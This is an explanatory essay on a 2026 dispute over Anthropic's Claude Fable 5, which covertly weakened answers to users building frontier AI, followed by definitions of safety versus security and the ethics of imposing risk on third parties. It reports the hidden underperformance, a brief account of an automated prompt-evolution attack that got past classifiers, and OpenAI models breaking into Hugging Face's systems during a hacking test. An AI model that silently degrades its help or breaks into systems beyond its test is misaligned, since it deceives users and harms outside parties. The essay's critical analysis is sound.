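# What counts as AI safety: protecting third parties from harm versus protecting a developer's capability lead

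## The June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5

AI companies restrict what their models will do and who may use them, and they describe many of these restrictions as safety measures. Which ones protect people outside the company from harm, and which protect the company's lead over its rivals?

The question of what counts as AI safety became a practical one in June 2026, in a dispute over Claude Fable 5, a model from the American developer Anthropic. The model gave users weaker answers, without telling them, when they seemed to be building a large AI model of their own. Anthropic listed this limit as a safeguard, alongside limits on help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. AI researchers protested, and within two days the company agreed to make the limit visible but did not remove it.

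### The model and its restricted areas

Claude Fable 5 is a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to answer questions, write code and carry out longer tasks. When Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, it was a frontier model, meaning a model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Anthropic had kept models of this class from the public since April. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, this was partly because the company considered them too skilled at getting past cybersecurity defenses. In June it released one underlying model as two products: Mythos 5 for a small number of vetted partners, at first those who defend critical software, and Fable 5 for the general public, with extra limits.

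Anthropic described those limits in the model's system card, the developer's report on how it tested the model, what risks it found and which safeguards it applied. Section 1.5 of the 319-page *System Card* (2026) covers four restricted areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and "frontier LLM development". Anthropic's three examples of the last area were building pretraining pipelines (the systems that run the first and largest stage of a model's training), work on the infrastructure that spreads training over many chips, and the design of chips for machine learning.

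The safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation were visible to users. A classifier, which is a separate program, read requests or answers and flagged those in a restricted category. When it flagged a request, the system passed the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and told the user. More than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback, according to Anthropic's launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*.

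The limit on AI development worked differently. Anthropic has since replaced its original description, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved the wording. There would be no fallback and no notice. Fable 5 would go on answering, and the safeguard would make the answers less useful. Anthropic mentioned three possible methods:

- prompt modification, which changes the text the model receives;
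- steering vectors, which push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it computes an answer;
- parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains the model's behavior by adjusting or adding a small number of its internal values.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. The estimate is some comfort to ordinary users who feared that the limit would affect them by accident. It does not measure the effect on rivals, because very few organizations train frontier models, and even a limit that crippled all of them would affect a tiny share of traffic. No one outside the company could check the figure while the limit stayed hidden.

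The disclosure was easy to miss. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, compares the system card with the launch post. In the post, Anthropic listed the areas its classifiers covered and promised that users would be told of every fallback, but did not mention the AI-development limit. A customer who read only the post could reasonably have thought that Fable 5 always told users when it held something back.

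### The company's reasons

Anthropic's main argument in section 1.5 was about risk. Anthropic cited a February 2026 risk report in which it had worried about speeding up AI development overall, and particularly about "accelerating other AI developers in building powerful AI systems" that would be as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". By this reasoning, Fable 5 could help a developer that takes fewer precautions build a powerful model, and that model could harm people who had no say in the matter, so Anthropic should withhold the help. This is part of a wider argument that a careful developer's lead protects the public. Anthropic added that it was unsure how severe the risk was.

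The step about precautions is the weak one. The limit depended on the subject of a request, so it applied equally to rivals with excellent safeguards and rivals with none. Anthropic's original text had also cited recent models' ability to accelerate their own development, but the revised section no longer includes that clause.

A second reason was contractual. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade users to build competing models with Claude, and Anthropic wrote that enforcing this ban by technical means would avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms". This is reasonable because, as *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explains, a contract mainly restrains people who intend to keep it, and so many AI engineers use Claude that a competitor's use is hard to pick out. But the ban does not depend on whether a model is dangerous. The consumer terms forbid using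 the service "to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models", which on its face covers a student's spam filter. A maker of accounting software could have a similar clause and also want to enforce it.

Anthropic told Fortune that such a ban is standard across the industry, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. That remark is about contracts, and is not evidence that any other developer enforces its ban by weakening or rerouting answers.

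Anthropic gave the third reason only after the protests. A company spokesperson told Fortune that the United States and its allies have an edge in advanced chips and in the software that runs them at full power, and that the safeguards keep Claude from eroding that edge, for instance by optimizing chips that foreign adversaries develop. This would explain why chip design was on the list and why Anthropic wanted something stronger than a contract, since a foreign state's developers have little to fear from an American company's terms of service. It does not explain why an American university or a European start-up should get worse answers too. Neither the original nor the revised section 1.5 mentions foreign adversaries, so although the reason may be sincere, it does not account for how Anthropic first presented the limit.

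### What the critics objected to

In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) collected reactions from open-source researchers, who often criticize Anthropic, and from AI safety experts who usually side with it. Both groups were angry, though not always about the same thing.

Nathan Lambert, who builds openly available models and most recently led work at the research institute AI2, called the hidden limit "appalling". Writing in Interconnects, he compared it with Anthropic's cyber and biology filters. Those seemed oversensitive to him, but Anthropic had announced them, told users when they triggered and was within its rights to have them. He argued that if building frontier AI were dangerous in the same way, Anthropic would also have had a classifier that openly downgraded AI research requests. He concluded that the company had mixed reasonable safety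 policies with "quietly rolled-out market entrenchment tactics". Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people it serves intend, and Lambert considered a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user plainly misaligned.

Secrecy does not establish a commercial motive. A company that sincerely feared reckless rivals might hide its limit from them for the same reason that a bank does not publish its fraud rules. When Anthropic introduced a visible classifier, Lambert credited it with quickly addressing a key concern but said the change had not fully repaired the broken trust.

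Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected to the withholding itself. Neyshabur imagined the model refusing to help people who apply AI to cancer and going "a bit dumb" on the AI part of Alzheimer's research, and argued that concentrating these capabilities slows science and is bad for humanity on balance. Read literally, the limit would not have applied to such people, since Anthropic described a narrow target and wrote that the vast majority of AI development and research should be unaffected.

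In practice, though, the safeguard could affect much more than its stated target. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that frontier LLM development has no clear border with the rest of AI research, and that Anthropic's earlier filters had a record of flagging harmless requests. Safety research was among the work that might be affected. People who study how to train models to behave well, or how to read a model's internal workings, use many of the same methods as people who build frontier models. Researchers consulted for the essay could not tell whether Fable 5 would hold back when helping them, and several hesitated to use it at all. If the model does speed up research, a measure that Anthropic justified on safety grounds was slowing some safety research.

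Secrecy made that problem worse because users could not report mistakes they did not know about. When a visible filter blocks a harmless request, the user can complain and the developer can correct the filter. The hidden limit could have widened over time, and users would have noticed at most that the model seemed worse.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of each major system card, took a position between the company and its critics. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Mowshowitz accepted the restriction itself, arguing that Anthropic may reasonably refuse to let others use its best product to build competing ones, whether for commercial reasons, out of worry about careless competitors, or both. But Mowshowitz called the secrecy a serious mistake and also objected that the company had buried the disclosure and framed the limit as purely a safety mechanism.

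Mowshowitz opposes the secrecy, arguing that users can live with rules they dislike if they can see them. Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit affected 0.03% of requests. Mowshowitz argues that if 3% of requests came from people who wondered whether they had been affected, and who distrusted every odd answer about machine learning, their suspicion would do more damage than an open limit that triggered ten times as often.

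Jeremy Howard of the nonprofit Fast.ai objected that Anthropic kept for itself the use it denied to everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, warned that the affair made the charge that AI safety is a cover for monopoly more credible.

Critics complained both that Anthropic hid the limit and that it had such a limit at all. Lambert's argument rests mostly on the hiding, while Neyshabur's would apply even if Anthropic had disclosed the limit prominently. Mowshowitz accepted the complaint about secrecy but rejected the one about the restriction. The difference matters because a company can settle the complaint about secrecy by adding a notice.

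### The reversal

On 10 June, the day after the release, Anthropic said it would make the limit visible and apologized for having made "the wrong tradeoff". A fuller statement from the company appears in Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. From that week, flagged requests about frontier LLM development would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8, as cyber and biology requests already did. Programs that sent flagged requests through the API would receive a refusal with a reason.

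The statement also gave a reason for the original secrecy. People can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target and ship sooner, with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake).

The explanation is technically sound. If a filter tells users when it flags a request, someone trying to get around it can change a few words and try again. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes an automated version of this attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The attack succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers by evolving prompts based on whether the filter caught them. A user who gets only a somewhat worse answer learns much less about what the filter catches. A visible filter has to compensate by blocking a wider range of requests, including more innocent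 ones. Mowshowitz thought this was the company's real reasoning.

The same essay on LessWrong raises a question that Anthropic's statement does not answer. If hidden limits resist attack better, why did the company not use them against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a successful evasion could kill people? Anthropic had already worked for years on its classifiers for dangerous biology, so it may have had a visible filter ready for that area but not for AI development. That would fit its remark about shipping quickly. It would also mean that Anthropic hid the limits because of its release schedule, which is a much weaker reason for deceiving users than preventing a catastrophe.

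A drawback of visibility was that users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the new classifiers, as the company warned Goldman. One reader of the LessWrong essay reported being downgraded to Opus 4.8 after asking Fable 5 to check the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. This is only one anecdote, but it is the sort of error Anthropic had warned about.

Anthropic kept the limit despite the complaint about having one. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the company would continue to downgrade some requests because its terms ban competing systems and because of national security. The software developer Simon Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wrote that it would be far better to drop the whole category of refusals.

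### The revised system card

Anthropic issued a corrected system card on 11 June that listed the changes. Two details in it are relevant to the limit's purpose.

In section 1.5, Anthropic justified the limit by citing the risk of helping developers with weaker safeguards, but in the heading of section 7.6, some 230 pages later, it refers to "our competitive use safeguards". Section 7.6 is about model welfare, the possibility that an AI system has experiences that matter morally. There Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden limit caused repeated reasoning failures and apparent distress in the model, and that the version it launched did not increase such distress.

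A heading in a chapter on another subject is weak evidence of motive, and "competitive use" may just be a convenient name for the uses that the contract forbids. The heading is still some evidence, because people writing about the model's welfare had no need to defend the limit to the public, and they used a name for it that refers to competition.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer limits, fell short of one of the capability thresholds in the company's safety policy. That threshold covers AI systems that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons and AI itself. After extensive internal use, the model did not seem close to replacing the company's own researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones. The company also did not observe a sustained doubling of its pace of progress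 that it could credit to AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran its own tests and reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's.

Anthropic held that the model did not speed up AI research to a dangerous degree, but also that it had to keep others from using the model to speed up their own AI research. Mowshowitz noticed the tension and suspected that something was missing from the account.

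The two positions can both be true. A model may help a rival long before it doubles anyone's speed, and Anthropic was as concerned about the rival's safeguards as about its pace. Anthropic also blocked frontier biology research, even though it judged that the model did not reach its threshold for help with novel weapons. But it called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and wrote that the model could materially improve an expert team's chances of developing such a weapon. It did not report that the model came as close to its threshold for AI research. By the company's own assessment, then, the limit on AI development addressed a more distant danger than the limit on biology did, and it also hindered competitors.

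The assessment may be too low. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it still considered the threshold uncrossed. Mowshowitz (2026) disputed this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing a new METR estimate that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. If METR is right, the safety argument for keeping such a model away from reckless developers is stronger than Anthropic's documents suggest.

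### The limit in later models

In the months after June, Anthropic said little or nothing about the limit in its public descriptions of its models. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. The summary and introduction of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model give biology and cybersecurity as the examples of domains with extra safeguards, and the contents list no longer has a section on novel safeguards. The opening of Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, also mentions cybersecurity and biology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a fall of about 60% for cybersecurity and about 40% for biology, but gives no figure for AI development.

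Anthropic still had the limit in late November 2026, though these documents might suggest that the company had quietly dropped it. Its guide for programmers, *Refusals and fallback*, included a refusal category named "frontier_llm" at that time. The guide covers Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and two smaller models, all of which have classifiers. It does not specify which categories apply to which models, and it does not list Fable 5.2, so it is unclear exactly which of the newer models the limit covers.

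The guide also contains some evidence on false positives. Anthropic charges customers for certain refused requests even when the model produces no output, to discourage people from testing its safeguards at scale. It does this only in categories where it measures low volumes of false positives, which as of September 2026 included "frontier_llm". This counts against the fear that the classifier would constantly interrupt ordinary research, although a low volume could also mean that few people send borderline requests.

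The guide's definitions of the refusal categories reveal more about the limit's purpose. A cyber refusal means that the request could enable cyber harm, such as the development of malware. A biology refusal means that it could enable biological harm. A "frontier_llm" refusal means that the request could help someone develop competing AI models, which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. A table of error categories can't be expected to give full justifications, but the cyber and biology entries are just as short and still refer to harm. The entry for AI development refers to competition and a contract, and does not mention the developers with weaker safeguards who were the main reason given in June.

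## Safety and security: which way the harm runs

The contrast between harm and competition in Anthropic's guide is not enough to define safety, because a developer that loses customers to a rival is also harmed. Engineers face a similar problem with power plants and aircraft, which can both cause damage and be damaged. Many of them sort the cases by the direction of the harm.

### Outward and inward harm

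*Safety vs. Security?*, a 2006 paper by Line, Nordland, Røstad and Tøndel, ties safety to what a system does to its environment and security to what the environment does to the system. The environment is everything outside the system, including people. A chemical plant that leaks gas into a town has a safety problem. If an intruder gets into the plant's control computers, that is a security problem, and it is also a safety problem if the intruder can cause a leak.

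Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, makes the direction of harm explicit in its entry *safety* (2013), which defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk "to the outside". According to the same entry, many languages have only one word for safety and security. Chinese is an example, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) proposes a separate Chinese term for security so that engineers can discuss how safety and security affect each other.

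In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) applied the distinction to AI and criticized AI researchers for confusing safety with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values. A system can do exactly what its makers intend and still hurt somebody, because the intention may be harmful or have effects nobody explored. Safety therefore has to center on "the lack of harm to others".

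In one of Khlaaf's examples, an ordinary requirement for a self-driving car is that it gets into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, traveling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than two meters per second squared. The ordinary requirement serves the passenger, while the safety requirement protects other road users, who may have no connection to the car's manufacturer. By the same reasoning, a filter on an AI model can work as its developer intended without being a safety measure.

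### Accident and malice

Other engineers distinguish safety from security by whether anyone intends harm. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* (2022) treats safety as controlling recognized hazards, mainly environmental conditions and human error, and security as withstanding an intelligent adversary.

Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, tried to clear up the confusion between these usages, which they considered a serious problem in protecting critical infrastructure, where several engineering professions have to work together. SEMA stands for system, environment, malicious and accidental. As Karanikas (2018), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Safety and Security*, summarizes it, the framework treats direction and malice as two distinctions. A typical safety risk is accidental and runs outward from the system, and a typical security risk is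 malicious and runs inward. Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations, shown here with examples from AI:

| | Accidental | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| From the model outward | A model gives a nurse the wrong dose and a patient falls ill | A criminal uses a model to write malware that shuts down a hospital |
| From outside to the model | A power failure stops the service | A thief copies the model |

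Nearly everyone would call the wrong dose a safety problem and the theft a security problem. The attack on the hospital is harder to label because the harm runs outward but somebody intends it.

Limits on AI help with cyberattacks and biological weapons guard mainly against people who mean harm, so they would fall outside safety if it covered only accidents. That definition would also group a terrorist with a competitor who copies a model, since both are adversaries, although the terrorist threatens the public and the competitor threatens the developer. Because the question is whom a restriction protects, the direction of the harm is a better guide than intent.

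Malice is also difficult to apply as a test. *The Conceptual and Scientific Demarcation of Security in Contrast to Safety* (2019) notes that intention alone cannot separate the fields, because it plays a part in safety research too, and suggests distinguishing malicious from non-malicious instead. Karanikas adds that many accidents begin with someone deliberately doing something that later proves wrong. In practice, even a clearly malicious act may be classed as a safety event, as investigators classed the crash of Germanwings flight 9525, which the co-pilot caused on purpose.

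Karanikas also objects to using the direction of harm to separate safety from security. Attackers can be inside a system, as when two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards assassinated her in 1984. The 2011 Fukushima nuclear disaster began outside the plant and also did great damage outside it. The bodyguard case shows that the direction of harm can depend on where one draws the system's boundary, and there is no general rule for drawing it. Fukushima is less of a problem. A tsunami started the chain of events, but the plant released the radiation, and a wall that prevents the release protects the neighbors whether the initial cause is a natural event or an attack. To classify a protective measure, one has to trace the harm to the people it finally reaches.

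### How broad "harm" can get

Some definitions of safety do not mention the direction of harm. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, for people who write technical standards. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.

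A company's market position is not on that list, though a developer's lawyer might argue that a trade secret is property and that copying damages it. The guide's idea of tolerable risk partly answers this argument. What is tolerable depends on the current values of society, and most societies accept, and even encourage, the risk that a company loses customers to a better or cheaper product. But they do not accept theft of trade secrets, so the lawyer could still argue that such theft counts as harm under the guide's wording.

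Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, takes a much broader view, in which a loss can involve anything that stakeholders value, including a mission or a reputation. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), which builds on the US Defense Department's ethical principles for AI, similarly counts an undesirable impact on "mission outcomes" as harm. Security engineers can be just as broad in what they protect. In *System Security*, Winstead, Chan and Willett describe the assets that security protects as "anything of value".

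Under a literal reading of the broad definition, a developer's loss of market position is a safety loss. The developer is a stakeholder in its own model and values being ahead, so it is harmed if a rival uses the model to catch up. A rule that stops the rival prevents that loss.

Engineers have good reasons to define loss this way within a project. The builders of an uncrewed spacecraft want to find every way they could lose it, and the methods that uncover a fatal defect in an airliner will also uncover a defect that ruins the mission. A broad analysis can also reveal causes of injury that a narrow technical review would miss. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which draws seven lessons for AI from Leveson's work, starts from the view that design choices in the model or algorithm alone cannot make an AI system safe. The analysis must also cover how people use the system,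 whom it affects and which institutions surround it.

The problem arises when stakeholders want opposite things. Everyone involved with the spacecraft wants it to survive, but a developer and the public may disagree about whether the developer should keep its lead. When a rival catches up, the developer loses that lead, but customers may benefit from lower prices and more choice.

According to *Assurance of System Safety* (2019), a survey of safety methods, Burns and colleagues proposed in 1992 that safety concerns absolute harm and security concerns relative harm. Losing a capability lead is a relative harm, because it happens only when someone else catches up. When malware deprives a person of hospital treatment, the harm is absolute, because it doesn't depend on how anyone else is doing.

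If "safety" covers every loss that any stakeholder cares about, calling a restriction a safety measure no longer gives the public a reason to accept it. Engineers can keep the broad method and avoid this problem by recording who would suffer each loss. ISO and IEC similarly advise standards writers to replace the adjective "safety" with the objective wherever possible, so that a "safety helmet" becomes a "protective helmet". A developer that followed this advice would say whether a filter blocks help with biological weapons or help for competitors, and customers could judge each filter on its merits.

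### What AI safety should include

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend what they call the Safety Conception, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They think many researchers would agree if asked, but act on narrower views. One such view limits the field to catastrophes from future systems, and another treats it as a branch of safety engineering.

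They use conceptual engineering, which means asking what a concept should be, given what people need it for. They want a concept of AI safety that explains why the field's typical projects belong together and helps reduce harm from AI.

They point out that most technical work in the field consists of experiments on existing models and has no special connection to catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from, and a definition that puts these in different fields hides the common cause. The engineering view leaves out work that nearly everyone counts as AI safety, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power and proposals to license large models.

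They compare how well research communities organized around each of the three definitions would reduce harm. A community that ranks projects only by how much harm each would prevent should do better than one that rules out some useful projects in advance. One worry is that work on catastrophes would then get less attention. They answer that this work would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm.

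The argument from explanation is stronger than the comparison of communities, which is close to true by construction because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that the first community chooses its projects by the harm they prevent. They offer no data on whether real funders and governments would choose that way after adopting a wider definition.

The Safety Conception is broad, but it mostly excludes questions about who may legitimately hold power, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and the use of AI to help people flourish. It also does not specify whose harm counts, which is a serious gap for restrictions on AI models. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count training AI on artists' work without their consent as a safety matter. If it is, a developer could argue that a rival's training on its model's answers is one too.

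But the artist never took part in the AI business and had the risk imposed from outside, whereas the developer built the system, sells access to it and profits from it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also list the private concentration of power and resources among the topics of AI safety. On their view, a restriction that preserves a large developer's lead could add to a harm that the field should study.

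### A working definition

A definition for judging restrictions has to specify whose harm counts. One possible definition is that a restriction is a safety measure to the extent that it is justified by harm from an AI system to people exposed to it, above all third parties. The restriction's defenders must also be able to describe how the system would lead to that harm. A third party is someone who is neither the developer nor the user and has not agreed to bear the risk.

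The survey *Assurance of System Safety* describes a similar scheme, with something to protect, an undesired event and an agent that causes it. For safety, the agent is the system and the things to protect are people, animals or the environment. For security, the agent is an attacker and the thing to protect may be information. For AI, the scheme also needs to include the path from the system to the harm, because a language model seldom injures anyone directly. It produces an answer or takes an action on a computer, and any injury comes later, often through someone else's decision.

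For a filter on dangerous biology, the source of harm is a model that can explain how to grow a pathogen, the path is a user who follows the explanation, and the victims are the people who catch the disease. For a rule against training competing models, the source may be a rival, the path may be copied abilities and lower prices, and the loser is the developer. That makes the rule a competitive restriction, meaning a measure justified by its effect on the developer's position. The word "insofar" allows for restrictions that protect both third parties and the developer's position. It also means that motive doesn't matter, so a filter that prevents an epidemic is a safety measure even if the developer installed it only to avoid lawsuits.

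### Four test cases

**Theft of model weights.** Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's classifiers. The theft is a security failure, and the developer is its immediate victim. It matters for safety if the thief or a buyer can use the model to hurt others. Bloomfield and colleagues coined the slogan "if it is not secure, it is not safe" for such cases. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* interprets this to mean that a security problem can defeat the argument that a system is safe without simply being a safety problem.

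How far protecting a model's weights counts as safety therefore depends on what the model can do. Guarding the weights protects the public if the model could help a criminal gang attack a water supply. But if equally capable models are already free to download, a theft adds little danger, and guarding the weights mainly protects the developer's investment. It is unclear whether guarding the weights meets the definition when nobody knows what the model can do, which is common with a new frontier model.

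**A user's self-harm.** Suppose a chatbot encourages a suicidal teenager to self-harm. The teenager is a user, not a third party, but is exposed to the system, and Guide 51 plainly covers anyone in that position. ISO/IEC tell standards writers to plan for misuse that suppliers can foresee, and for consumers who face greater risk because of age or mental condition. They put safe design first, then guards, then information for the user, which must not replace the other two, so a warning in the terms of service would not be enough.

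A healthy adult who asks how to climb alone without a rope is a harder case. The source, path and person are of the same kind, but this person may understand the danger and accept it. The definition does not determine how much that acceptance should count. That depends on why consent matters.

A developer may use a filter to stop its model from mocking the company's chief executive. If the only damage would be to the company's reputation, that is a loss in Leveson's broad sense, but the filter is not a safety measure under the working definition. A filter that stops the model from falsely accusing a private citizen of a crime is a safety measure because the citizen would suffer the harm, even if the developer is also glad to avoid bad publicity. A single filter may block both kinds of output.

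Insults to a social group are a less clear case. Khlaaf gives an example in which a model's biased text disproportionately harms some groups, and rates the possible severity as critical because the text could lead to physical or mental injury to several people. Many crude jokes would be hard to link to such injuries. The definition cannot resolve the dispute over whether an insult is a harm in itself, even if it has no further effects.

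When an outage takes a chatbot down for an afternoon, the developer loses revenue and most users lose some time. *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT* describes a worse outage, in which a railway couldn't run any trains because the IT system that scheduled trains and staff, and adjusted those schedules after incidents, had failed. Stopping the trains may have been the safest choice without that system, and passengers suffered delays instead of collisions. But if a hospital relies on a model to detect signs of heart failure, an outage could kill a patient, whether a hacker or a faulty cable caused it.

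So the classification depends on where people use the model. Khlaaf recommends a separate risk assessment for each intended use, based on a description of the conditions in which the system should work. That is difficult for a general-purpose model, whose developer may not know, for example, that a hospital relies on it.

Outages also raise the question of how long a path may be. A developer could argue that every lost sale leaves less money for safety research, so anything that protects its revenue eventually protects the public. The definition sets no maximum length, but it requires the developer to describe every step, including how the extra money would go to safety research and not to a larger model.

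## Third parties and consent: whose harm counts

People usually justify giving third parties priority on the grounds of consent. Someone who climbs a cliff without a rope chooses the risk and bears the result. But when a developer decides whether to release a model that could help a criminal cut off a town's water, it weighs its own revenue against a danger that falls mostly on the town. The residents have no part in that decision, and nothing ensures that it serves their interests.

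In a 2011 entry on risk for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that an ethics of risk has to consider who exposes whom to danger and whether the exposed person accepts it, as well as how much harm to expect. He compares exposing one person to a 90% chance of death with exposing each of a hundred people to a 1% chance. The first choice kills 0.9 people on average and the second kills one, so a rule that minimizes expected deaths favors exposing one person to a likely death.

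If consent matters because it shows that the person at risk has weighed the danger and expects to gain, it should count heavily when that person understands the danger and could easily refuse. A healthy adult who asks a chatbot about climbing without a rope meets those conditions, but a suicidal teenager does not, and a customer who clicked through the terms of service may not.

### Who has agreed to what

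| Group | What they have accepted | What they stand to gain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and investors | Competition, and the chance of losing their money | Profit and influence |
| Users | The terms of service, and the dangers they understand | The model's help |
| Rivals | Competition from the developer | Ideas they can learn from, and customers if the developer stumbles |
| Bystanders | Nothing | Better medicine or cheaper goods, if these reach them |
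| Future people | Nothing, since nobody can ask them | Possibly a great deal, though they also inherit any lasting damage |

Investors have the clearest warning, since Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" as a risk factor in its share prospectus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. Someone who reads that and buys the shares has accepted the risk that the shares become worthless, but cannot accept the danger to humanity on anyone else's behalf.

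Contracts between businesses also can't show that third parties agreed to anything. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, complains in a summary of its model liability bill that developers use these contracts to push responsibility onto smaller firms. Such a contract can settle which company pays, but a hospital's patients, for example, never signed it.

A company can be a third party to one harm and not to another. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of the models' hacking abilities. OpenAI did not realize it was responsible until nearly a week later, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to reporting cited in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026). Hugging Face works in the AI industry and has accepted competition there,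 but it never agreed to a break-in, so it was a third party to that harm. Even a direct rival is a third party if a developer's agent wipes its servers, but not if its complaint is that the developer has a better model.

### When one person may put another at risk

A strict requirement of consent would block ordinary activities. If every resident of a town had to agree before anyone could drive there, each could veto everyone else's driving, and the result, Hansson writes, would be "a society of stalemates". A workable account has to permit driving but forbid playing Russian roulette on a sleeping neighbor, even if the gun does not go off.

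Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked whether, under theories based on individual rights, imposing a small chance of injury on someone violates their right not to be injured by others. If every chance does, nobody may drive. If only chances above some threshold do, defenders of these theories have to explain where the threshold lies. Nozick saw no principled place for one, since the same tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights.

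One option is to allow risky acts as long as the person responsible pays for any damage. Nozick raised two difficulties with this. If people could break each other's arms as long as they paid compensation, everyone would live in fear, and nobody would compensate those who were afraid but escaped injury. Some people also create risks of damage that they could never afford to pay for. Nozick asked why others should bear the harm that results from these people's freedom, but he worried that a society that banned every such risk would hardly be free.

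Nozick concluded that a society may ban some risky activities but must compensate people whom the ban puts at a disadvantage. A person with epilepsy, for example, might drive for a lifetime without an accident. If others ban that person from driving to protect themselves, they should compensate for the loss, because driving is a normal and important part of life. They owe nothing to someone they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers. Nozick's political purpose, as the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains, was to justify letting a dominant protective agency, the beginning of a state, stop outsiders from enforcing justice privately, as long as it compensates them.

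An activity's normality seems a poor guide to whether it is permissible. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, points out that making toast would be just as innocent if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and that a deadly lottery would still be unacceptable if it were a tradition.

The philosopher David McCarthy takes the option that Nozick found too strict. As Smith describes his view, everyone has a right that others not expose them to any risk of harm, however slight, but infringing a right is permissible when the reasons for doing so sufficiently outweigh the burden on the person who holds it. For example, someone who suddenly falls ill may take another person's medicine without asking if they would otherwise die. On this view, driving infringes other people's rights, but drivers usually have good enough reasons.

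An example of McCarthy's shows the advantage of counting every imposed risk as an infringement, rather than only risks above a threshold. A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond he shares with one neighbor, who would face a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm, or in a river, where a million people downstream would each face a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. If the threshold lies between these two risks, dumping in the river infringes nobody's right. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance that dumping in the river harms at least one person is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63%. McCarthy counts a million infringements at the river and one at the pond. A popular AI model is more like the river, since it can expose a huge number of people to a tiny risk each.

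The main objection is that McCarthy makes rights too easy to outweigh. Making toast creates a very small risk of a fire that kills a neighbor. If wanting toast is enough to outweigh the neighbor's right, that right gives the neighbor little protection. McCarthy also has to explain why making toast is acceptable when Russian roulette is not, even if the roulette is less dangerous than the toaster because the player picks at random from a huge number of guns and only one is loaded. McCarthy answers that the player intends to impose the risk. Smith replies with a man whose toaster is broken and who agrees to pull the trigger in exchange for a slice of toast. He wants only the toast, but his act is hardly any better than the player's. This counterexample is convincing, and it also means that a developer can't excuse a risk merely by saying that it never intended harm.

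Hansson also starts from a right not to be exposed to risks to one's health or property, and also lets other considerations override it, but differs from McCarthy on what those considerations are. For Hansson, imposing a risk can be acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. One driver endangers another, but the other may drive too, and both benefit from living in a place with cars. This reply to the driving objection does not require each person's consent. It does require that the system benefit the person exposed to the risk, whereas McCarthy's test could in principle be met by a strong enough benefit to somebody else.

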